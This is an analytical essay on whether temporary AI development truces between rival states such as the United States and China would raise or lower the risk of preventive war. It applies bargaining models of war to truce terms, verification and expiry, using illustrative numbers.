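# Do temporary AI truces between rival states lower or raise the risk of preventive war?

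## What an AI truce is and how it could affect the risk of war

An AI truce is an agreement between rival states to halt or slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for a limited time, after which either side may resume. Most proposals concern the United States and China. No two governments have ever made such an agreement. Proponents mostly want time to make AI safe, because they fear that a race would push both countries into building systems that nobody can control. But a truce could also affect the risk of war. Scholars of war have long argued that a state that expects to lose ground to a rival may decide to fight while it still has a good chance of winning, and advanced AI might shift power between countries further and faster than earlier technologies did. A truce could remove the fear of falling behind, delay it for some years, or make it worse by setting a date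 for the race to resume.

### The technology in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. There is less agreement on what counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects definitions based on economic output, matching the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, having the versatility of a well-educated adult, and automating nearly all of AI research. A model could meet one of these definitions and miss another, so a treaty that banned "AGI" without specifying a test would give both governments grounds to dispute what it covered.

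The American government's use of "super intelligence" can mislead readers, because at a summit in September 2026 the White House adopted it as its name for AI of every kind, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The American text from that summit uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI"; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both.

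Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It matters to a truce because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres, but they cannot check ideas this way.

A state might start a preventive war because it fears that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the rival could impose its will on other states, including nuclear-armed ones, and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that AI could give anyone such a lead. The leading state would have to reduce the expected damage from a retaliatory strike to a bearable level, which would require meeting several demanding technical conditions. But they worry that this doubt may not do much to prevent war, because a government that merely believes its rival is close to such a lead could judge even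 a risk of nuclear war worth running. So to lower the risk of war, a truce has to change what the state that is falling behind expects, and slowing AI development may or may not do that.

### The terms of a truce

A truce needs terms on four matters: what it limits, how long it lasts, how the parties check it and how it ends.

The obvious thing to limit is the large training run, the long computation that produces a new model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a cap on the size of new runs can be mild, which slows development, or severe, which stops it. A truce could also cap the number of chips or restrict research into better methods. A truce on training runs alone would leave three sources of growth free to continue. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware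 grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms add a factor of 3. Together these multiply to a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective" compute. The two hardware factors alone would multiply to roughly 740 over five years if firms kept increasing their spending at the same rate, which they might not do once the biggest runs had stopped.

Plan A, a proposal in the scenario *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is one example of how long a truce could last and how it could be checked. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only where auditors can see it.

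A truce can expire on a set date or after an event, such as both governments accepting that a safety problem has a solution. It can also break down early because one side cheats or walks out. Some designs try to make a breakdown less dangerous. In Plan A, described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the parties would destroy the compute they had built since the deal. They could do this by giving each other kill switches, or by placing new data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the other's territory.

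*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft agreement that comes close to a permanent ban, which has no expiry date. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed safely, which might take decades. Neither government would know in advance when the restrictions would end.

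Arms-control treaties can also have no end date, but that doesn't guarantee they will last. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had unlimited duration but let either party leave on six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. The blog essay *Introducing Plan A* (2026), from Astral Codex Ten, says the biggest risk of going too slowly is the likely collapse of the deal. If both parties expect a ban to fail within twenty years, it affects their incentive to attack much as a truce with an unknown end date would.

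A channel for talks is another kind of arrangement, one that limits nothing. The United States and China agreed on one in September 2026, with a line for reporting AI incidents. In November, as Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), their leaders agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. That agreement covers only how AI is used, so both countries remain free to build what they like.

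### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

In a preventive war, a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. In a pre-emptive attack, a state strikes because it believes the rival is about to strike. The political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes the two by motive. Pre-emptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, and they hope to gain by moving first. Preventers want a war in the short term because they expect a worse war, or a worse position, if they wait.

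Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, with Egyptian troops massed in the Sinai, is the usual example of pre-emption, though historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was preventive. The case for it rested on what Iraq might do with weapons it could eventually acquire, and few people expected an Iraqi attack that spring. The Bush administration nevertheless called its doctrine "pre-emption", and some writers on AI still confuse the terms. They call a strike on a rival's superintelligence project "pre-emptive", but it is preventive unless the rival is about to attack.

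A hotline can stop a pre-emptive attack by clearing up a false alarm, but it does little to stop a preventive attack by a government that correctly understands the situation and expects to be much weaker in five years. A truce affects that expectation for as long as it lasts. An air raid on a single data centre and an invasion can both be preventive attacks, so two people who give different odds of "war" may only disagree about how large an attack counts as war.

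### Compared with what, and over what period

Whether a truce reduces the risk of war depends on what would happen without it and on the period considered. The two natural comparisons are continued racing, in which both states develop AI as fast as they can, and a lasting settlement, meaning an arrangement without an end date that both sides trust. Such a settlement could be a ban that holds, joint control of the strongest systems, or a believable promise by the leading state not to use its lead to threaten the other's survival (the option that Patell and Guest explore). The risk can be assessed during the truce, around its expiry, or over the whole period from signature to some later year.

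Suppose the chance of preventive war is 2 per cent a year while rival states race to develop AI. A five-year truce cuts this to 0.5 per cent a year, but the chance jumps to 8 per cent in the sixth year, when the truce expires, and then returns to 2 per cent. A lasting settlement keeps it at 0.5 per cent a year. These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Years 1 to 5 | Year 6 | All ten years |
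|---|---|---|---|
| Continued racing | 9.6% | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| Five-year truce | 2.5% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Lasting settlement | 2.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The truce makes war much less likely than racing does for the first five years, but more likely in the sixth, when the chance of war is 8 per cent. Over the decade, the chance of war is about one percentage point lower with the truce than with racing. If the sixth-year chance were 10 per cent instead, the ten-year chance with the truce would rise to 19.0 per cent, and racing would be safer. The two options are equally risky when the sixth-year chance is a little above 9 per cent. A lasting settlement is safer than the truce whether the sixth-year chance is 8 or 10 per cent.

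Most of the case for a pause rests on comparing it with racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper, models rival superpowers and concludes that a mutual moratorium on superintelligence need not go against a state's self-interest. This answers critics who think every state must prefer to race, but it leaves open whether a temporary moratorium is better than a permanent settlement. That question matters only if a permanent settlement is on offer. If it isn't, a truce might be the only way to reach one, or it might remove the urgency that would have produced one.

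The dangerous period around a truce's expiry begins before the date, because a state that fears the restart of AI development gains nothing by waiting for it. A truce that only delays a war may still do good or harm, since the later war would be fought with different weapons.

### How a truce might help or harm

The ways a truce could lower the risk of war all depend on using the time it provides. Governments could learn what the new AI systems can do, and might find that they had feared them too much or too little. Inspectors could build and test their instruments before any state's security depended on them. Each side could harden its missile forces, computer networks and power grids, so that its rival's later lead in AI would threaten it less.

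The harmful effects of a truce come from its ending or from hidden activity. An end date marks a last chance to strike before the rival resumes AI development. Either side might make secret progress and come out ahead. Chips and unused ideas that accumulate during the truce could turn a gradual shift in power into a sudden one.

### What the evidence can show

Nobody has tried an AI truce, so every test of its effect on war is indirect, and each kind of evidence has different weaknesses. The American government was not keen on the idea in 2026. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause." His reason was that China would not.

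In the main example of Gan's formal model, two rivals can sustain a pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates. A model like this can help identify which quantities matter, here the cost of monitoring, but it can't predict how long a real pause would last.

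Unlike historians, experimenters in a laboratory can shift power in one group, hold it steady in another, and watch what the players do. But the players risk small sums of money, not lives. Crisis exercises with officials or specialists come closer to real deliberation, but there are few of them, and each depends heavily on who takes part. They are therefore better at revealing options and misunderstandings than at measuring how often leaders would choose war.

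Statistics on power shifts, pacts and ceasefires cover many real decisions, but states choose which agreements to make, and this biases the results. Rivals that sign a pact may already have little wish to fight, which makes the pact look more effective than it is. Ceasefires have the opposite bias because they follow wars and so involve the worst enemies. Researchers can correct for some of this bias but never all of it.

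Past power transitions show what leaders feared, and leaders' own papers sometimes show why they acted. But each transition had many causes, and the cases that ended in war are better known than those in which a declining state accepted its decline. The Cold War involved nuclear weapons and a real pause in testing, but seismographs could detect many nuclear tests, and no instrument can detect a better algorithm. Time-limited nuclear deals are closest in form to an AI truce because they have caps, inspectors and expiry dates. However, they restrain one weaker state while the others keep their arsenals, whereas an AI truce would bind both rivals.

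Surveys, forecasts and official statements matter more than usual here because they show what people now expect of AI, and expectations drive preventive war. They do not show that those expectations are right, or that a government holding them would attack. Specialists also disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. Among the researchers Patell and Guest cite, Hendrycks and colleagues rate the likelihood highest and Burdette and colleagues rate it lowest.

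## Why an expected loss of power can lead to war

Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta, and historians have explained many later wars the same way. But fear of decline doesn't by itself explain why a state fights instead of bargaining. War kills people and wrecks property, leaving rivals with less to divide, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand on roughly the outcome a war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fail to reach such a bargain, and later theories of preventive war mostly start from his answer.

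### The bargain that should prevent war

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, which could be territory, trade or influence over a region. The rising side would win a war with probability 0.4 and the declining side with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy value worth 0.1 to each side. War is then worth 0.3 to the rising side and 0.5 to the declining side. Any peaceful split that gives the rising side between 0.3 and 0.5, and the declining side the rest, is at least as good for both as war. The width of this range, here 0.2, always equals the total value that fighting would destroy.

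So an explanation of war has to show what keeps the two sides from settling within that range. Fearon argues that many familiar explanations don't do this. Without a world government, nothing stops states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they would choose a destructive war over a deal. The claim that a declining state does better to fight early leaves the same question unanswered.

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states go to war. One is private information. Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reasons to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew far better than Russia how good the Japanese army was, but it couldn't have proved this without exposing its war plans. The other is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some bargain to war, but one of them will have a reason to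 break it later and nobody can enforce it. Fearon traces preventive war to this problem.

He also considers prizes that cannot be split, which he thinks are rare. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over them are commitment problems too. Two states that want the same indivisible territory could draw lots for it, with the same odds as a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. They don't, because neither trusts the loser to accept the result.

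### Fearon's condition for preventive war

To bring in time, Fearon supposes that the two sides divide a prize of 1 in every period, forever. In each period the rising side makes a demand, and the declining side either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The rising side's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and rises to p2 in every later one. A benefit one period from now counts for d times as much as the same benefit today, where d is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream of prizes is worth 1/(1 − d). War imposes a one-time cost of c on the declining side. Both sides know all these numbers, so neither can bluff about them.

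It is easiest to work backwards:

1. After the shift, a war would be worth (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c to the declining side. The rising side knows this and will demand everything above it. So this is all that the declining side can expect from the second period on, even in peace.
2. In the first period, the most that the rising side can give up is the whole of that period's prize, worth 1. The best peace on offer is therefore worth 1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c].
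3. War at once is worth (1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

The declining side attacks if war at once is worth more than the best peace on offer. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and cancelling what they share leaves Fearon's condition:

d·p2 − p1 > c(1 − d)²

The left side grows with the size of the power shift. The right side is usually small, because a declining side bears the cost of war, c, if it fights now and loses almost as much if it waits. If it waits, the rising side will exploit its reluctance to fight when the two bargain later.

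Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war grows from p1 = 0.4 now to p2 = 0.6 next period, the discount factor is d = 0.9, and war costs the declining side 0.1. All values are shares of the whole stream of prizes, so one period's prize is worth 0.1. If the declining side fights now, it expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most the whole first-period prize, 0.1, plus 0.9 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.27 from later periods, for a total of 0.37. So the declining side fights even when the rising side offers it the whole first-period prize.

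The result changes if war costs enough:

| Cost of war to the declining side | Fighting now | Best peace on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | −0.10 | 0.10 |

With these numbers the declining side attacks as long as war would cost it less than half the prize. Nuclear weapons could plausibly push the cost to 0.7, where fighting is worth less than nothing. (The short formula would still give war at 0.7. It fails once the cost is above 0.4, because the rising side would then have to demand more than the whole prize, and there is no more to take.)

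At a war cost of 0.7, the declining side prefers peace only because the worst a stronger rival can do is take the prize. Suppose a rival with superintelligence could also topple the declining side's government or disarm it, and the declining side values that future at −0.3. Peace is then worth at most 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17, which is less than the −0.1 it expects from war. So whether nuclear weapons keep the peace here depends on how bad a government thinks life under a much stronger rival would be. Patell and Guest's worry about governments that would risk nuclear war is in effect a worry about how low they would set this value.

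### What the declining side fears

In Fearon's model, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than an attack. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of Gulf oil would have given it great bargaining power over a country that relied on oil. Similarly, a government that worries about a rival's lead in AI might be concerned about trade terms, its allies' loyalty or Taiwan, and promises never to attack it would not reassure it on any of these.

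The argument also holds without bad intentions or misunderstanding. Germany and Austria feared Russia's growing army in 1914. Fearon points out that Russia might gladly have promised to leave the Balkans alone in exchange for not being attacked, but such a promise was hardly worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a bolder Russian policy, so Russia would have followed one. Fearon doesn't claim that this logic caused the war by itself. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but fear of decline made them more willing to risk war.

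*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay, applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to a race for superintelligence and judges the commitment problem the more dangerous. Fearon's model of that problem fits in one respect, because nobody has suggested how a state with superintelligence could bind itself to terms it accepted before it had the technology. But the model also assumes that everyone knows each side's chance of winning a war before and after the shift in power (p1 and p2), and no government knows how AI will change its chance. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops that assumption. In its model, states have to estimate future power shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. AI may weaken this calming effect, because governments that worry about superintelligence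 are reacting to forecasts of a break with the past, and past capabilities are a poor guide to such a change.

### How large and how fast a shift must be

Fearon gives the rising side all the bargaining power, since it makes every demand. Powell's more general condition holds whoever makes the offers. He asks what each side could lock in by force at a given time. Call this M1 for the rising side and M2 for the declining side, and let B be the value of everything there is to divide. The rising side cannot credibly promise to accept less in the next period than it could then take by force. So the most it can offer is everything today, plus whatever remains tomorrow after it has taken that amount. War follows if

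d·M1(next period) − M1(now) > B − [M1(now) + M2(now)]

The left side is how much the rising state's payoff from war grows in one period, and the right side is the surplus from peace, which fighting would destroy. War occurs when power shifts too fast for the gains from peace to compensate.

The earlier example fails this test if war costs the rising side 0.1 too, because the rising side's war payoff grows by 0.15, less than the 0.2 surplus from peace. If the declining side got the better of every later bargain, peace would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to it, more than the 0.5 it gets by fighting. War is certain only if the rising side's cost is below about 0.04, or if its chance of winning rises to about 0.66 instead of 0.6. The attack in Fearon's version therefore depends on the rising side driving a hard bargain once it is strong. Anything that strengthened the declining side's position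 in later talks, such as an ally or a veto in a joint institution, would make the attack less attractive.

Powell's condition compares only one period with the next, so it can understate the danger of slow shifts in power. Krainin, Ramsay and Wang, in *War with Sovereign Debt*, list persistence, along with size and speed, among the things that make a power shift more likely to cause war. Suppose d is 0.95, war costs each side 0.1, and the rising side's chance of winning climbs by 0.1 a period, from 0.4 to 0.9. No single step comes close to meeting Powell's condition, because each adds at most 0.08 to the rising side's war payoff after discounting, and the surplus is 0.2. But over all five periods, the declining side does better by fighting at once, which is worth 0.5 to it. Peace is worth only about 0.38, even if the declining side receives the entire prize until the shift is complete and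 afterwards keeps everything the rising side could not take by force. A government could therefore find each year of its rival's AI progress tolerable and still decide to attack now.

Powell also argues that a state may go to war if it expects arming indefinitely to deter a rival to cost more than removing the threat by force. An expensive, open-ended AI race could give states this motive even if their relative strength never changed.

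### Borrowing, and how fighting settles the matter

In Fearon's example the rising side falls short by 0.13 of the whole prize, or 1.3 periods' worth. It expects to collect 0.7 of the prize in every later period but can't spend that money yet. Krainin and colleagues describe preventive war as a liquidity problem, and ask what happens if the rising side can borrow against its future gains and hand the money over now. Their illustration assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.95, even odds of winning after the shift and a war that costs half a year's prize. The rising side's future gains, which the standard model leaves out of the bargaining, are then worth about nine times what there is to divide today.

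Borrowing prevents some wars in their model but not all. Lenders charge interest, and the loan may cost the rising side more than a war would. Lenders also worry that the rise won't happen, leaving the borrower unable to repay. Unlikely but extreme shifts are therefore the hardest to finance, and the paper's example is a nuclear weapons programme. Superintelligence seems an even clearer example. A state might have a one-in-ten chance of building it within a few years, and no bank would lend large sums at those odds. Krainin and colleagues also assume that the borrower pays whenever it can, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore its creditors. A government that fears for its survival may not accept money at all.

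Destroying one side would end a war caused by a commitment problem, but that is unusual. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) counts 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended short of total military victory. In those 67 wars, the two sides made peace while both could still fight. If a commitment problem started such a war, something must have changed to let it end.

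Their model treats war as a series of battles with a chance to negotiate before each one. A state that attacks while its rival is keeping the peace gains a sudden advantage, so no agreement holds when there is a lot to seize. But each battle destroys resources on both sides, which leaves less for a surprise attack to win. Eventually the threat of renewed fighting is enough to deter such an attack and the two sides settle, though by then they may have lost more than the prize was worth. In their model, large, rapid power shifts are necessary for war but don't guarantee it, since peace also depends on whether each side can credibly threaten to fight on for long enough.

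The power shift in this model comes from surprise, so the model applies only loosely to AI. A war that wrecked both countries' chip factories and data centres might end in a similar way, with neither side conquered and both less able to race. But the researchers and their methods would mostly survive, so the power shift could start again once the factories were rebuilt.

### Could the rising side limit its own power?

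Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects to this argument. A rising state that faces attack because it will become too strong could instead agree to be less strong. A promise to limit its demands later isn't credible, but scrapping a weapons programme today reduces what it can demand later.

He tests this with a two-period game in which the sides bargain over both a territory and military resources. Each side's share of the resources sets its chance of winning a war in the next period. With complete information, war never happens, however large or fast the power shift would otherwise have been. In the worked example above, the rising side only has to hold its chance of winning to about 0.45, instead of letting it reach 0.6, for the declining side to prefer peace. The rising side would still do much better than by fighting.

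States have sometimes shown such restraint. In the eighteenth century, the French foreign minister Choiseul limited the rebuilding of his country's navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's so as not to provoke an attack. The European Coal and Steel Community, which France and West Germany set up with their neighbours in 1951, put two industries essential to war under a common authority that could monitor them and impose fines, while leaving the German economy free to grow. Chadefaux thinks there are many more cases than historians can see, because a state that expects a build-up to alarm its rivals may never start one.

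A limit on compute would be the AI version of the coal and steel arrangement. Chadefaux also describes the conditions under which restraint fails, and AI research meets several of them.

Knowledge is the obvious difficulty, because a state can't hand over or destroy what its scientists know. Chadefaux plays this down, suggesting that if power is treated as the product of material and immaterial capabilities, a state can always reach the required level by cutting the material part. That would work for AI, but the cuts would have to continue. If compute and better algorithms count equally, and algorithms improve threefold a year as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a state would have to give up two-thirds of its compute every year to keep its power constant. A fixed cap on compute would let the power shift continue.

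Some capabilities are also hard to divide in a bargain. A state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, so its rival may find any concession short of giving up the bomb too small. AI could have a similar threshold, for example when systems can do AI research without human help. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it lies, which makes it hard to stop just below it.

AI makes countries rich as well as strong. Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. He shows that when wealth and power are the same thing, war can occur if the two sides value the future differently, because an impatient rising side won't give up enough now. Governments that want the profits from AI before the next election are impatient in this sense.

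A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against every other country, and it may prefer to fight if this would harm it enough. The United States and China might each accept a limit that binds the other, but refuse one that would let a third country catch up.

Finally, leaders may be unable to keep their promises. In 1930 a would-be assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, after he had signed a naval agreement that the army and many on the right saw as treason. Even a leader who overcomes domestic opposition can't bind the next one, so the declining side has to allow for the possibility that a successor will break the agreement.

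None of this refutes Chadefaux's main result that a fast power shift isn't enough to explain war. But it means that restraint in AI has to cover the right things and keep tightening. His proof also assumes that each side can see what the other has given up.

### If each side can see the other arming

Fearon and Powell treat a shift in power as something that simply happens, as when one economy outgrows another. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to invest in military power, and that a rival can deter such investment by threatening preventive war. In this theory, peace prevails if the investment decision is perfectly transparent, and war requires uncertainty. A state that can arm in secret may try to finish before its rival can respond, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

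Suppose, as in the worked example, that the two sides split the prize according to their odds of winning a war, with 0.4 for the rising side and 0.6 for the declining side, and that a war would leave each 0.1 worse off. If the rising side arms openly, the declining side attacks, and the rising side ends up with 0.3, less than the 0.4 it gets by not arming. If it arms secretly and its rival doesn't find out in time, it ends up with 0.67. So it will be tempted to arm secretly unless the chance of being found out in time is above roughly 73 per cent.

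The declining side has a similar problem, because it can't be sure whether its rival is secretly arming. It gets 0.6 if the rival is honest, 0.33 if the rival is secretly arming, and 0.5 if it attacks now. It does better by attacking once it thinks the chance of secret arming is above about 37 per cent, so it might well attack an honest rival. If it lost only 0.02 by fighting, the threshold would fall to about 10 per cent. Methods of attack that do the attacker less harm, such as sabotage or hacking, therefore make a government more willing to act on suspicion.

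By this argument, AI monitoring can directly help prevent war. But inspectors can check hardware more easily than ideas, and they could miss a better training method or a finished model that a company kept internal. Rival states would therefore remain uncertain about the developments most likely to produce a sudden lead.

AI also fits poorly with the assumption that power shifts result from military decisions. Private companies build most AI for their customers, and the military gains are partly a by-product. AI therefore falls somewhere between the arms programmes that Debs and Monteiro consider and the ordinary economic growth that they set aside. A threat can deter a government from building a bomb, but it is harder to see how one would deter hundreds of firms from improving their products unless the threatened government is willing to stop them.

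The threat of a preventive attack deters a rising side from arming only if the declining side would be better off attacking. When the declining side's losses from war are 0.7, it does better to accept almost any peace than to fight, and a rising side that knows this can arm openly. Two nuclear powers could therefore monitor each other's AI programmes perfectly and still race, unless one of them came to believe that losing the race would be worse than a nuclear war.

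## What a truce changes in the theory

Fearon's model has no truce, but one is easy to add. The numbers here are the same as in the worked example: the rising side's chance of winning a war goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the discount factor is 0.9, war subtracts 0.1 from the declining side's expected value, and one period's prize is worth 0.1 of the whole stream. Without a truce the declining side attacks, because fighting is worth 0.5 to it and the best peace on offer is worth only 0.37.

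The truce calculations below extend Fearon's example and do not come from any published study. The inputs are invented, so the results indicate which terms of a truce matter but not how likely war is. They apply only where the damage war would do to the declining side is worth less than half the prize, or where that side expects something worse than losing the prize.

### What happens at expiry

Suppose a truce freezes AI development completely. The rising side's chance of winning a war stays at 0.4 until the truce expires, then reaches 0.6 one period later. At expiry, the declining side faces the same choice it would have faced without a truce. Fighting is worth 0.5 to it and peace is worth 0.37, so it attacks.

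Both sides still gain from the delay, because the damage from war comes later. If the truce lasts five periods, with the declining side getting 0.6 of each prize and the rising side 0.4, then signing the truce and fighting afterwards is worth about 0.54 to the declining side, compared with 0.5 for fighting now. The rising side gets about 0.34 instead of 0.3, assuming it also loses 0.1 from war. So two governments could sensibly sign a truce that both expect to end in war.

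Payments during the truce don't change the declining side's choice at expiry, because it keeps the money whether or not it fights. Even if the rising side handed over the entire prize in all five periods, the declining side would still compare 0.5 from war with 0.37 from peace. A payment helps only if it depends on peace after expiry. A third party could, for example, hold a deposit worth a little over 0.13 of the whole prize and release it to the declining side once the shift had passed without an attack. A rising side that saved its 0.4 share of each period's prize would need about four periods to build up the deposit. A truce could therefore give it time to save money that lenders, in the model of Krainin and colleagues, may refuse to advance. The arrangement would need a custodian that neither state could rob, and a government that fears for its survival may not be interested in a deposit.

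The rising side also has a reason not to let the truce expire. War at expiry would leave it with 0.3, and renewing the freeze would leave it with at least that. If it expects an attack at expiry, it does better to renew each time, which makes the temporary truce effectively permanent. Chadefaux's argument for restraint thus applies at each expiry date. It fails if the government can't restrain its own firms, if a third country is catching up, or if the rising side doubts that its rival would attack.

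Otherwise, the choice at expiry changes only if the parties used the truce to change something else. If the declining side hardened its missile forces and networks, so that resumption would raise its rival's chance of winning to no more than 0.45, peace would be worth up to 0.505 to the declining side, and it would no longer have a motive to attack.

### Paying the rising side to hold back

In all these examples the money goes to the side that is losing ground. It can also go to a state that could build a dangerous capability and agrees not to. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models such deals for nuclear weapons, which the rising side must pay to build. In the model, a credible threat of preventive war deters the rising side from building, and so does a high enough cost, even without a threat. When neither deters it, the declining side immediately makes concessions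 worth as much as the programme would be, and the rising side accepts them.

The worked example can show all three. Suppose the two sides split each prize according to their odds of winning a war. The rising side then gets 0.4 if it never builds. If it builds, it gets 0.04 in the first period and 0.54 from later periods, a total of 0.58 before subtracting the cost of building.

- If building costs more than 0.18, the rising side doesn't bother.
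- If building costs 0.1 and war would cost the declining side 0.1, an attack is worth 0.5 to the declining side and letting the rival build is worth 0.42. The threat to attack is credible, so the rising side holds back without payment.
- If building costs 0.1 but war would cost the declining side 0.3, an attack is worth only 0.3 and the threat is empty. The declining side can then offer 0.48 of every prize, which is what the rising side would get by building. It keeps 0.52, which is better than 0.42.

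Such a deal lasts because both sides know that the rising side would start building if the concessions stopped. *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements*, a blog commentary at Duck of Minerva, notes that the other side must therefore keep making concessions in every period, forever. A fixed-term truce whose concessions end on the same date gives the rising side a strong reason to resume building.

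Persuading a rival not to build AI is harder than persuading it not to build a bomb. Spaniel's deal works because the rising side saves money by not building, but a country that stops building AI gives up income. If building AI brought its owner profits worth 0.1 instead of costing 0.1, the declining side would have to offer 0.68 of every prize, leaving itself 0.32, and would do better to let its rival build. A deal becomes worthwhile again if both governments think that building advanced AI too soon could be disastrous for both, since each would gain from avoiding that.

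### How fast development resumes

The declining side's motive to attack when a truce expires comes from the jump in its rival's chance of winning a war, so a truce that ends gradually can remove that motive. Suppose the rising side's chance climbs from 0.4 to 0.6 in four steps of 0.05. At each step, the most the declining side can get from peace is that period's whole prize plus what it could still win by force in the next period.

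| Rising side's chance now | Chance next period | Fighting now | Best peace on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.400 | 0.415 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.350 | 0.370 |

Peace is always slightly better than war for the rising side's rival. Three equal steps would not work, because peace at the first step would be worth only 0.49 to the rival. To prevent an attack, the rising side has to give up 95 per cent of the first prize and still 80 per cent of the fourth, before it can take 70 per cent of every later one. It would willingly do this if it trusted the calculation, since the total is worth 0.5 to it and a war only 0.3. Later steps can safely be a little larger than earlier ones, so the first relaxation of a truce calls for the most caution.

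Suppose that the rising side would have grown in these four steps anyway, without any truce. Racing would then have been peaceful. A truce of four periods that bans large training runs, but lets chips and research ideas pile up, delays this growth until the truce expires. The rising side's chance then jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 at once, and the declining side again compares 0.5 with 0.37, so the truce has created a motive for war. Any jump of more than about 0.055, a little over a quarter of the growth held back, is enough to do this.

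Whether the end of a truce is dangerous therefore depends on what the truce leaves unrestricted. If it stops everything, the four gentle steps begin later. If it stops only the visible part, a timetable for lifting the limits in stages could turn the jump at the end back into steps. But each stage strengthens the rising side and weakens its rival's threat to fight if the timetable is broken.

### Secret progress and inspections

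A declining side may also worry that the truce isn't holding. A breakout means resuming the forbidden activity, secretly or openly, to gain a lead before the other side can answer. Let q be the chance, in any one period, that the rising side completes a secret breakout and reaches 0.6. If the declining side keeps the peace, it gets at most the whole prize today, worth 0.1. Next period it can win 0.5 by force if nothing has happened, or 0.3 if the breakout has succeeded. Peace is then worth at most

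0.1 + 0.9 × [0.5(1 − q) + 0.3q] = 0.55 − 0.18q

This falls below 0.5 once q passes about 28 per cent, and the declining side then attacks during the truce. That threshold holds only if the rival is unusually generous. If the declining side gets only 0.6 of the current prize, it attacks once q passes 6 per cent.

q is the chance that the rival tries to break out multiplied by the chance that nobody notices within the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which the other side can no longer respond. If the declining side thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival will try to break out, but inspectors would catch half of all breakouts in time, q is 20 per cent and the truce survives. A longer response window gives inspectors more time to catch a breakout, so it lowers q, as more trust would.

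Arms control has remained rare, and Coe and Vaynman (2020) offer an explanation. Monitoring thorough enough to assure each side that the other is complying often also reveals things that threaten the security of the state being inspected. This tradeoff complicates the case, set out in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), that more monitoring leads to more agreements.

In the worked example, a small leak of information is enough to make the declining side reject inspections. Suppose inspections would cut q from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, which raises the value of peace to the declining side from 0.478 to 0.532. But the inspections are mutual, and what the rival's inspectors learn lowers the declining side's chance of winning a war by 0.05. Peace is then worth 0.487, and the declining side would rather fight than admit the inspectors. It accepts inspections only if they lower its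 chance of winning by less than about 0.035.

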